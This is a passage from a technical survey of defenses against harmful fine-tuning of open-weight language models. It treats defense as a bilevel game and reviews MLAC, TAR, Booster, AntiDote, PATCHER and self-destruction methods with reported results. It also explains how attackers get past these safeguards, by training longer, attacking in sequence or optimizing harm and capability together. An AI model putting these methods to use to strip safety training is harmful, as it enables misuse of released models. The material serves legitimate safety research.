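| 10 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | about 37,600 |
| Unlimited | 0 | none is enough |

Moving the starting weight further from $h$ is a reasonable defense against ten steps and a hopeless one against a hundred.

Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, ran into the same fading influence while pursuing the opposite goal. They wanted starting weights from which a model could learn new tasks quickly. Their solution was to add a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert y-x\rVert^2$ to the follower's loss, which keeps the trained weights close to the starting ones. With $H$ for the Hessian of the original loss, the Jacobian becomes

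$$\frac{dy^*}{dx} = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\mu} H\right)^{-1}$$

For the single weight, the sensitivity is $\mu/(\mu+c)$. Setting $\mu$ to about $0.54c$ gives 0.35, the same as a ten-step attack. The method needs at most about twice the memory of a single gradient, however long the follower trains. But an attacker has no reason to include this penalty, so a defender would use $\mu$ as a rough substitute for the attacker's budget.

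### Differentiating through the attack

Unrolling models the budget directly. The developer simulates $K$ steps of fine-tuning from the released weights and differentiates the endpoint. With $H_k$ for the Hessian after $k$ steps, the Jacobian is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{dy_K}{dx} = (I-\eta H_{K-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_1)(I-\eta H_0)$$

In practice, the developer runs the attack forward, computes $\partial F/\partial y$ at the endpoint, and multiplies that vector by the factors one at a time, from last to first. The result is exact for an attacker who takes these same $K$ steps.

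The backward pass uses the weights from every step, so memory use grows with the length of the attack. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' test on a four-layer image network, unrolling filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card after about 16 steps. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing its weights from a hundred steps would take 1.4 terabytes. The developer can recompute some of these weights instead of storing them, but this takes more time.

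A common way to save memory in other bilevel problems is truncation, which differentiates through only the last few steps. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) found in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* that it often performs about as well as the exact gradient, with far less memory and half the computation time. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) proves that, for strongly convex problems, the error falls exponentially with the number of steps kept. These results concern settings such as tuning a training penalty, where the leader's choice affects every step. In a plain fine-tuning attack, the leader's choice enters only at the start, which truncation discards, so the truncated Jacobian is zero.

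More unrolled steps don't always give a better derivative either. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, compare the unrolled Jacobian with that of a fully trained follower. If each step multiplies the follower's distance from its solution by at most $\rho < 1$, the error after $k$ steps is at most

$$\rho^k E_0 + k\,\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma e_0$$

Here $E_0$ is the initial error in the Jacobian, $e_0$ is the follower's initial distance from its solution, and $\Gamma$ depends on how the update rule changes with the leader's choice and along the path. With $\rho = 0.9$, the factor $k\rho^{k-1}$ rises from 1 at the first step to 3.9 at the ninth and tenth, and doesn't fall below 1 until the thirty-fifth. For a plain fine-tuning attack, $\Gamma$ is zero because the update rule doesn't depend on the released weights. The problem can return if the developer adds Rajeswaran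 and colleagues' distance penalty, which makes every step depend on those weights.

### Leaving out the Jacobian

A first-order method runs the simulated attack, computes the gradient of the developer's loss at the endpoint, and applies it to the released weights as if the Jacobian were the identity matrix. It doesn't have to store the attack's path or compute second derivatives. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation in its defense, TAR, because differentiating through the attack may not be feasible.

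In the one-weight example, a first-order method uses a sensitivity of 1 for an attack of any length. That is 11 percent above the true value for one step, nearly three times the true value for ten steps, and about 37,600 times the true value for a hundred. The sign is right, so the developer moves the weight in the right direction but overestimates the effect, greatly so for long attacks.

With more than one weight, a first-order method can also get the direction of the hypergradient wrong. Take two weights that don't interact, with step size times curvature equal to 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. After a hundred steps, the sensitivities are 0.00003 and 0.37. The true hypergradient favors changing the second weight, since the attack will erase almost all of any change to the first. A first-order method treats both sensitivities as 1, so it may put much of its update into the first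 weight.

The first-order approximation sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared it with full unrolling on recognizing handwritten characters from one example each. With five characters to choose from, accuracy was 98.7 percent with full unrolling and 98.3 percent with the approximation, but with twenty the gap grew to 95.8 versus 89.4 percent. Those models adapted in a few steps and had no adversary, so the results provide little evidence about attacks with hundreds of steps.

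Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments also show that the developer's choice of loss affects how much of an attack the model resists. When they trained the model to raise the attacker's prediction loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and stayed low afterward. When they trained it to make the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible, the same first-order method eventually hindered the whole simulated attack. The approximation alone therefore doesn't explain why the first objective worked only in the early steps, where the released weights have the most influence.

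### How the error grows with the length of the attack

Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, bound the error of the first-order method. In their Proposition 1, the real attack takes $T$ steps of gradient descent and the developer simulates $S$ of them, with $S \le T$. The developer wants the attacked model to keep a low loss on safe responses. Let $g$ be the true gradient of that loss with respect to the released weights after the real attack, and $\hat g$ the first-order estimate from the simulated one. The relative error is $\sigma = \lVert \hat g - g\rVert / \lVert g \rVert$, and

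$$\sigma \le (1-\eta M_-)^{-T}\,(1-\eta M_+ G)^{-(T-S)} - 1$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ are upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and the developer's losses. $G$ limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the developer's over the steps that the simulation leaves out. For a small enough step size, the bound is approximately

$$\eta\,\big[\,M_-\,T + M_+\,G\,(T-S)\,\big]$$

Simulating more steps shrinks the part that contains $T-S$, which disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The part $\eta M_- T$ remains because it comes from leaving out the Jacobian, and it grows with the length of the real attack.

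The one-weight example reaches the exact bound. With $S = T$ and $\eta M_- = 0.1$, the relative error is $0.9^{-T}-1$, which is 0.11 at one step, 1.9 at ten and about 37,600 at a hundred. The small-step approximation gives 0.1, 1 and 10, so it greatly underestimates the error for long attacks unless the step size is much smaller.

If the error is below 1, a sufficiently small update in the estimated direction is guaranteed to improve the developer's true objective. In the example, this guarantee no longer holds after six steps, but the estimate still points in a direction that improves the objective at a hundred steps. A bound above 1 therefore does not prove that a defense will fail.

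Proposition 1 also assumes that the developer simulates the attack with the attacker's data and step size. It covers plain gradient descent, whereas Wen and colleagues' defense, PATCHER, simulates attacks with the AdamW optimizer. The result is a good reason to simulate longer attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will survive one.

### Penalties and learned attackers

Penalty methods turn the two nested problems into one. Let $V(x) = \min_y f(x,y)$ be the lowest loss the follower can reach. The gap $f(x,y)-V(x)$ is zero at a best response and positive everywhere else, so the leader can solve

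$$\min_{x,y}\; F(x,y) + \lambda\,\big[f(x,y)-V(x)\big]$$

In each round, the developer trains one copy of the follower to estimate $V(x)$, then adjusts $x$ and a second copy, $y$, together. A larger $\lambda$ forces $y$ closer to a best response. The method needs only first derivatives. Shen and colleagues explain that such methods can rely on conditions weaker than strong convexity, such as the follower's gradient being large wherever its loss is well above the minimum.

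Penalty methods can misrepresent an attacker because they choose $y$ partly to suit the developer. They break ties in the developer's favor (the optimistic solution), and with a finite $\lambda$ the simulated attacker may give up some of its own objective to help the developer. Penalties also don't solve the problem of unlimited training, because in a plain fine-tuning attack neither $f$ nor $V$ depends on the released weights, so the penalty provides no gradient for changing them.

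Computing $V(x)$ is harder when the follower's loss is non-convex, because it requires finding that loss's global minimum, as *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level* (Jiang, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2025) points out. A penalty method can stop where the gradient of the gap is small but the gap itself is large, so the developer defends against an attacker who is far from its best response. The paper proposes evaluating the follower's loss on a grid of points instead. The number of points needed to cover the space can grow exponentially with the number of follower variables, so this works for small problems but not for a neural network's weights.

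A developer can also train a second network to act as the attacker. Wen and colleagues describe one such defense, AntiDote, which alternates between training a network to generate harmful LoRA corrections and training the model to withstand them. Once trained, such a network can produce an attack in one pass instead of $K$ fine-tuning steps, but the developer must keep retraining it as the defended model changes.

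The generated attacks can be weaker than real fine-tuning, and a generator of LoRA corrections can't represent an attack that changes every weight freely. A developer who differentiates through the generator can also get the wrong derivative even when the generated attack is correct. In the one-weight example, the generator could output the correct endpoint for the current $w$ while ignoring $w$ entirely, so its sensitivity would be 0 instead of $0.9^K$. Training it on attacks from several starting weights would help, but would require more simulations.

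| Method | Cost | Main source of error | Sensitivity for the ten-step attack (true value 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | Train to a minimum, then solve a linear system; memory doesn't grow with attack length | Assumes a unique minimum that the attacker reaches | 0 |
| Full unrolling | $K$ steps forward and back; memory grows with $K$ | The real attack may differ from the simulated one | 0.35 |
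| First-order | $K$ steps forward and one gradient at the end | Leaves out the Jacobian | 1 |
| Penalty | Repeated training of the follower, with first derivatives only | A finite penalty weight, and local minima | 0 |
| Learned attacker | One pass per attack, plus training the network | A weak attacker, or one with the wrong sensitivity | Depends on the network |

### Networks with many optima

Networks have many optima, and the starting weights can determine which one an attack reaches. If there were only one harmful optimum, an attacker who trained for long enough would always reach it, whatever the starting weights.

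Suppose the attacker's loss is $\tfrac14(y^2-1)^2$, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Both minima fit the attacker's training data perfectly, but only the model at 1 can answer harmful requests that weren't in the data. With a step size of 0.1, an attack that starts at 0.2 ends at 1, and one that starts at −0.2 ends at −1. If the developer releases the model at −0.2, this attacker will never reach 1, however many steps it takes.

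The hypergradient is a poor guide to this kind of defense. Close to the ridge, each step multiplies the sensitivity by about 1.1, so for an attack that starts at 0.01, the sensitivity is about 2.6 after ten steps. Close to either minimum, each step multiplies it by about 0.8, so it shrinks toward zero. A developer who differentiates through a very long attack therefore gets a value near zero from almost any starting weight, which gives no indication that a better minimum for the developer lies across the ridge.

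The attacker can cross the ridge too. Adding 0.4 to the weight before training moves the start from −0.2 to 0.2. An attacker who doesn't know where the ridge is can try several changes and keep whichever model works best.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how easily a small change in a network's weights alters where training ends. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing the weights of one. They then checked whether the loss rose along a straight line between the weights of the two trained networks. Such a rise indicates that the copies ended in different low-loss regions. For an image classifier, changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to cause this. Changes made 0.5 percent of the way through training already had a much weaker effect.

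Attackers start from pretrained models, which Kwok and colleagues found to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. Stability varied greatly by task, though, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it. When they fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, the last version was the least stable on two of the five tasks. So a developer may be able to steer some attacks into a different valley by changing the released weights. But Kwok and colleagues trained their networks long enough to reach similar performance, so a different valley need not be worse for the attacker.

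The optimum the attacker reaches also depends on how it trains. Vicol and colleagues show that common bilevel algorithms generally find neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic solution, because the starting point and the details of the optimization determine which of several equally good optima they reach. A defense that works against the simulated optimizer can therefore fail against one that takes larger or noisier steps. To guarantee its defense, the developer would have to show that no training procedure available to the attacker produces a useful harmful model, and derivatives along a few simulated paths can't establish that.

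## Defenses trained against a simulated fine-tuning attack

A developer can't test every way of retraining a released model. In published defenses, developers instead prepare the model for a limited attack, which they often simulate during safety training, and rely on some of the protection carrying over to stronger attacks. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen such defenses by what each is meant to deny the attacker and by the loss it minimizes.

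Twelve of the fifteen defenses use what the survey calls anchoring, which is meant to keep harmful loss high by making harmful training ineffective. SEAM, CTRAP and SDD aim for self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but is meant to make it ruin the model's general capability.

### Four loss templates

All the defenses build on an alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, which adds the capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ to a safety loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ that is low when the model refuses harmful prompts. Including $\mathcal{L}_c$ rules out trivial defenses such as overwriting the model with noise.

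One template makes the model robust to bounded perturbations:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights $\theta$ or to the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes before its output. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer prepares for. Vaccine perturbs activations, and VAA perturbs weights. The simulated attacker damages both the model's refusals and its capability, whereas a real attacker wants to keep the capability.

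Another template removes information that harmful behavior depends on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha\,P(\theta, \mathcal{D}_h) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_h$ is the harmful loss and $\mathcal{D}_h$ is a set of harmful examples. The penalty $P$ is low when the model's activations on those examples carry little usable structure. RepNoise, for instance, pushes these activations toward random noise. This training loss does not include a simulated attacker.

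Look-ahead defenses simulate an attack and score the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

The simulated attack can be one gradient step, many steps, or a patch that another network generates. Depending on $R$, the same template can train a model that still refuses after the attack or one that the attack makes useless.

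Coupling defenses tie progress on harmful data to damage on a set of ordinary examples, $\mathcal{D}_c$, without simulating an attack. An extra term $C$ trains this link into the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + C(\theta, \mathcal{D}_c, \mathcal{D}_h)$$

The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under bounded perturbation in their table but under look-ahead in their text, and the limited-rank patches it generates arguably fit both.

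### Fine-tuning inside the training loop

MLAC, the oldest of these defenses, runs a short fine-tuning attack inside every training step. Henderson and colleagues wanted a model that could identify people's professions from short biographies but that nobody could easily retrain to identify their gender. Each of MLAC's 50,000 training steps works as follows:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for $K$ steps.
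2. Measure the harmful loss after each of those steps on a separate batch of examples.
3. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the desired task and raise the average harmful loss from step 2.
4. Adjust the attacker's output layer and learning rate to lower that same harmful loss.

With $\ell_d$ for the loss on professions and $\ell_k$ for the loss on gender after $k$ attack steps, the third step is

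$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \Big( \ell_d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k \Big)$$

Henderson and colleagues implement this with a software library that differentiates through an inner training loop, so MLAC uses unrolling rather than a first-order shortcut. With only two labels, a model can raise the harmful loss by reliably giving the wrong answer, which an attacker could simply reverse. To prevent this, the researchers rescale the attacked model's outputs as favorably as possible for the attacker before measuring the loss.

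Their measure of success compares the released model with the attacker's outside option, meaning what the attacker could achieve without it. Here the outside option is a randomly initialized model with weights $\theta_r$:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

$M$ is performance on the harmful task, $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ examples, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can try. If the result is zero or less, the released model gives the attacker no advantage.

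Training against 16 simulated steps brought harmful performance close to that of the random model, although the test attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps and pick the best of 50 configurations. A version with no simulated steps had no apparent effect. Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to reduce computation. Matching a random model is much harder for a modern chatbot, because the defense would have to cancel nearly everything that pretraining contributes to the harmful task.

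TAR applies the same idea to a model with 8 billion weights. Tamirisa and colleagues first install an ordinary safeguard, which for hazardous knowledge means training the model's activations on hazardous text to match random vectors. They then solve

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

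The simulated attacks run for 64 fine-tuning steps and vary in dataset and learning rate. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is very uncertain about hazardous text. To protect refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues instead use a preference loss (DPO) that is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ combines ordinary prediction loss with a penalty for changing the model's activations on harmless text.

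To reduce computation, TAR uses the first-order gradient and treats points along one 64-step run as separate attacks of different lengths, for example by measuring the loss at every fourth step. Training still took eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. Increasing the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps made the model resist a 1,000-step attack for longer.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 percent. They ran 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. Each attack ran for 500 steps.

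| Subject | Accuracy without a defense | Accuracy with TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% |

The best rival defense reached 61.3 percent on biosecurity. But the biosecurity version of TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent before any attack. Lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 recovered most of that loss but raised biosecurity accuracy after attack to 39.9 percent.

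The results for refusals were much weaker. The average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 63.9 percent for TAR and 72.5 percent for the original model. Before any fine-tuning, prompt attacks succeeded 31.4 percent of the time against TAR and 14.7 percent against the original.

The two aims are also hard to separate in TAR. When it stopped the attack from recovering hazardous knowledge, the attacked model's general accuracy was low too, which is the result a self-destruction defense is designed to produce.

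### Cheaper simulated attacks

Running 64 attack steps for each update takes a lot of compute. Booster shortens the attack to one step, AntiDote trains a network to generate the attack, and PATCHER runs a long attack but reuses the result many times.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, consider a fine-tuning service where some of the data that users upload are harmful. The provider minimizes

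$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \lambda \Big[ \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h(\theta') \Big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - r\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) \rVert}$$

The bracket measures how much the harmful loss falls after one step of length $r$. For small $r$, the drop is roughly $r$ times the size of the harmful gradient, so Booster favors models where the harmful loss is locally flat.

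A flat loss can mean that the model is either on a plateau far from harmful behavior or already near a harmful optimum. In the one-weight example, Booster's penalty pulls the released weight toward $h$, and only the safety loss holds it back. Huang and colleagues' measurements may show a similar effect. The Booster model began fine-tuning with a relatively low harmful loss that fell slowly, while an ordinarily aligned model began with a high harmful loss that soon dropped below Booster's.

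Booster drops the second derivatives and computes three gradients per update, one on safe data and two on harmful data, at $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Dropping them matters little for a short step unless the harmful gradient is already tiny, because the missing term shrinks with the square of $r$. With Booster, safety training on Llama-2-7B took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 8.5 gigabytes more memory.

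In the main test, users uploaded 1,000 examples of a sentiment classification task, 10 percent of them harmful, and the provider trained a LoRA adapter on them. Booster cut the attack success rate from 33.7 to 8.3 percent on Llama-2-7B, from 64.3 to 11.2 percent on Gemma-2-9B, and from 25.5 to 1.6 percent on Qwen2-7B. The protection weakened as the number of examples grew, and with 2,500 examples the rate on Llama-2-7B was 50.9 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for ordinary safety training. Booster also needs careful tuning, since raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the rate from 8.3 to 72.4 percent.

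Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, generate the simulated attack with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It computes each LoRA patch from the defended model's activations on a harmful prompt. Let $m$ be the patched model's log-probability of a safe answer minus its log-probability of a harmful one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Training alternates between two phases:

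- With the defender fixed, the hypernetwork learns to maximize the average of $\log \sigma(-m)$, so that its patches make harmful answers more likely.
- With the hypernetwork fixed, the defender, which is itself a rank-16 LoRA correction, learns to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$. It also minimizes a capability loss, which Sanyal and colleagues compute without the patch so that the attack doesn't distort it.

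AntiDote used three A6000 graphics processors for training. For a model with 12 billion weights, it was nearly as fast as Booster and used 73.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with Booster's 82.5.

In Sanyal and colleagues' main test, 20 percent of the fine-tuning data were harmful. The attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 5.9 percent with AntiDote, 8.8 percent with Booster, 28.5 percent with TAR and 38.1 percent with ordinary safety training. Across ten models, AntiDote's highest rate was 9.8 percent, and its rate was lower than Booster's on nine of the ten. These results are strong, but the goal was a defense that withstands any fine-tuning method with any budget, and low-rank patches cover only part of that range.

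PATCHER, the defense in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, targets attackers who change every weight. Each of its 15 rounds has two stages. In the attack stage, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the attack vector $\delta$, the total change in the weights. In the defense stage, the developer adds this same $\delta$ to the current model throughout 1,000 updates that minimize

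$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the model learns to refuse equally with and without the attack vector. The procedure simulates 4,500 attack steps in total, whereas running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

Reusing $\delta$ introduces error into the gradient, because the real attack on the updated model would be slightly different. Wen and colleagues prove that with $T$ attack steps and $k$ updates per vector, reuse adds about $\eta^2 M_- M_+ T k$ to their bound on the gradient's relative error. This is $k \eta M_+$ times the bound's term for leaving out the Jacobian, so reuse adds comparatively little error only while $k \eta M_+$ stays well below 1. In their experiments, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 8.8 percent with 200 updates per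 vector to 11.0 percent with 500 and 18.2 percent with the 1,000 they used in their main tests.

Those main tests fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. When the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, which also supplied the simulated attacks, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2 percent against PATCHER and 56.0 percent against ordinary safety training. With harmful examples from Toxic-DPO instead, the rates were 71.4 and 76.1 percent, so most of the benefit disappeared. On the larger Llama-3-8B, the BeaverTails attack succeeded 56.4 percent of the time against PATCHER and 90.7 percent against ordinary safety training.

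The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-Max, and PATCHER's 38-point lead on AdvBench after the BeaverTails attack comes from that judge. With four other language models as judges, PATCHER led by only 5.5 to 9.2 points.

They also compared the cost of the methods:

| Method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35.0 |
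| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 70.6 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44.1 |
| PATCHER, with both stages in parallel | 1.55 | 91.0 |

Attack success rates from different papers aren't comparable. Booster did very well in its own paper's tests and in Sanyal and colleagues' tests, but under Wen and colleagues' BeaverTails attack it was no better than ordinary safety training, with an attack success rate of 57.4 percent on AdvBench. TAR was much worse, at 91.2 percent.

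### Making harmful training destroy the model

Self-destruction defenses leave the attacker a path to harmful behavior but try to make it useless. SEAM does this through gradients. Let $g_h$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the harmful and capability losses. An attacker who takes a small step along $-g_h$ changes the capability loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_c \cdot g_h$$

SEAM trains the gradients on harmful and ordinary examples to point in opposing directions, so each step toward harmful behavior raises the loss on ordinary examples and reduces capability somewhat. It also trains refusals and raises the initial harmful loss, so the attacker has to lower that loss further. In *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), Wang and colleagues report that across a range of fine-tuning attacks, the attacker had to sacrifice either harmfulness or capability. They drew the ordinary examples from Alpaca.

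Unless the gradients are exactly opposite, some direction lowers both losses. For example, if $g_h = (1, 0)$ and $g_c = (-0.6, 0.8)$, a small step along $-g_h$ raises the capability loss by $0.6\eta$, but a step along $-(g_h + g_c)$ lowers each loss by $0.4\eta$. An attacker who trains for both goals at once can therefore avoid the trap, at least for that step. Wang and colleagues suggest further research on attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving capability.

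CTRAP follows the look-ahead template: the developer simulates one harmful fine-tuning step and trains the resulting model to answer general dialogue with a fixed error token. A harmful update should then push the model toward giving the same useless output to every prompt, while the released model behaves normally. Honest users still need to adapt the model, so the experiments in *CTRAP* (2025) also measure accuracy after fine-tuning on sentiment classification, news classification and mathematics problems.

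In SDD, the developer trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant answers, such as a recipe in response to a request for malware. An attacker then has to undo this mismatch, which should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. The method needs no second derivatives or inner loop. But its training never measures capability under attack, so only testing can confirm that capability collapses as predicted.

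### Which game each defense solves

These defenses either make local improvements to the model against a restricted attack or train it to have a property that should hinder an attack. None of them computes a Stackelberg solution, which would require finding the attacker's best response to every model the developer could release.

| Defense | Attack during training | Payoffs | What the training approximates |
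|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Up to 16 steps, partly learned | Zero-sum in the attacker's move | A local Stackelberg solution for a short attack |
| Booster | One step of fixed length | Zero-sum in the attacker's move | A local Stackelberg solution for an attacker who can move only that far |
| TAR | 64 steps, from a fixed list | General-sum | A good response to the average listed attack |
| PATCHER | 300 steps, reused for 1,000 updates | General-sum | Repeated responses to a fixed attack |
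| AntiDote | A generated low-rank patch | Nearly zero-sum | Alternating play against a learned attacker |
| CTRAP | One step | General-sum | A trap one step ahead |
| SEAM | None | General-sum | A condition on the attacker's next small step |
| SDD | None | Not modeled | Ordinary training, with no game |

In MLAC, the attacker tries to lower the loss on the harmful task and the developer tries to raise it. The developer's loss also includes a term for identifying professions, but that term doesn't depend on the attack, so the attacker's best attack is also the worst one for the developer. In TAR, the attacker tries to lower its prediction loss, while the developer wants the model to be uncertain or refuse, so the attacker's best attack need not be the worst one for the developer.

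AntiDote is almost zero-sum. The hypernetwork and the defender have opposite objectives on any one prompt, but the hypernetwork's loss puts most weight on prompts where the model is still safe, while the defender's loss puts most weight on prompts where the model already fails.

TAR and PATCHER also differ from a Stackelberg leader because their first-order gradients treat the attack's change to the weights as fixed while the developer adjusts the model, just as a Nash player treats an opponent's move as fixed.

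The difference can be large enough to make a defense counterproductive. In the ten-step attack on a single weight, moving the released weight by 1 moves the attacked weight by only 0.35. Suppose that a move of size $d$ reduces the model's capability by $d^2/2$, and that each unit of extra distance from $h$ after the attack is worth 1 to the developer. The Stackelberg choice is $d = 0.35$, for a net gain of 0.06. A first-order method treats the whole move as surviving the attack, so it chooses $d = 1$. The developer then loses 0.5 in capability for a benefit of 0.35, which is worse than having no defense. TAR's large drop in general accuracy fits this pattern, although the heavy weight on its resistance loss could explain it equally well.

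TAR also averages over its list of attacks, while a real attacker can try several and keep the best. One version of TAR held biosecurity accuracy to an average of 44.9 percent across the 26 test attacks, but accuracy reached 58.7 percent after attacks that trained on harmless and hazardous text in sequence. Tamirisa and colleagues found this weakness before release, so they were able to add a 64-step attack of this kind to the training list. The average then fell to 35.2 percent, and accuracy after the sequential attacks fell to 29.7 percent.

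## Fine-tuning attackers who differ from the simulation

An attacker who finds a weakness in a published model can keep exploiting it, so the value of a defense depends on how well it resists attacks its developer didn't simulate.

Real attackers can depart from the simulation in three ways. They can exceed the simulated budget, for instance by training for 3,000 steps when the developer simulated 64. They can stay within that budget but change the training settings or the data. Or they can use a different kind of attack, perhaps one that involves no training. In each case the developer was wrong about the attacker's choice set. A developer who knows the choice set can still mispredict the attacker's best response, because a simulation usually runs each attack once, while a real attacker can run it several times and keep the most useful model.

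### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses against an attacker with a larger budget: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning, which trains a model to unlearn harmful answers while slightly perturbing its weights. They applied each defense to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr.

Zloczower and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it with LoRA on 9,000 examples, all harmful, for three passes (3,375 training steps). They used three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way, for a total of 72 defended runs and 12 undefended ones. In each run they saved 21 checkpoints, spaced more closely at the start. At each checkpoint they measured harmfulness as the average StrongREJECT score (from 0 to 1) on 1,000 harmful prompts that weren't in the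 training data, and capability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the last checkpoint than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference by the end of the attack. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

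Other runs at the highest learning rate turned out quite differently:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

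Against Vaccine, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP, a self-destruction defense, removed some of the model's capability as intended, but most of it remained. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacker's final model did no better than chance on four-option questions. A sensible attacker would have stopped earlier, but that would only have reduced the trade-off, because VAA made Qwen3 lose capability as harmfulness rose at every learning rate.

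VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception, since its harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the defense had already substantially reduced the model's capability, which started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

The figure of 72 out of 72 overstates how badly the defenses failed, because even a tiny increase counts, and VAA on Zephyr is among the 72. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, as it did in the undefended runs, so many of these defenses were failing well before the attack became unusually long. Part of the reason may be that this attack used only harmful data, whereas Booster's main test, for example, used a dataset that was only 10 percent harmful.

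The experiments have other limits. Each run used a single random seed, and all runs used the same dataset and training objective. The second and third passes repeated the same examples, so the attacker got more training steps but no new data. For four of the defenses, Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings partly by using the same capability questions they later reported results on. They tested none of the defenses that try to remove harmful information, such as RepNoise. The attacks also stopped after three passes, and a longer attack might still break VAA on Zephyr.

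Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, went up to 100 passes on Llama-2-7B. They compared four existing defenses with their own, BECON, which is meant to slow harmful training from the released weights. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flags as harmful:

| Defense | 5 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes | 5 passes at ten times the learning rate |
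|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 43.4 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 55.1 | 59.4 | 54.4 |
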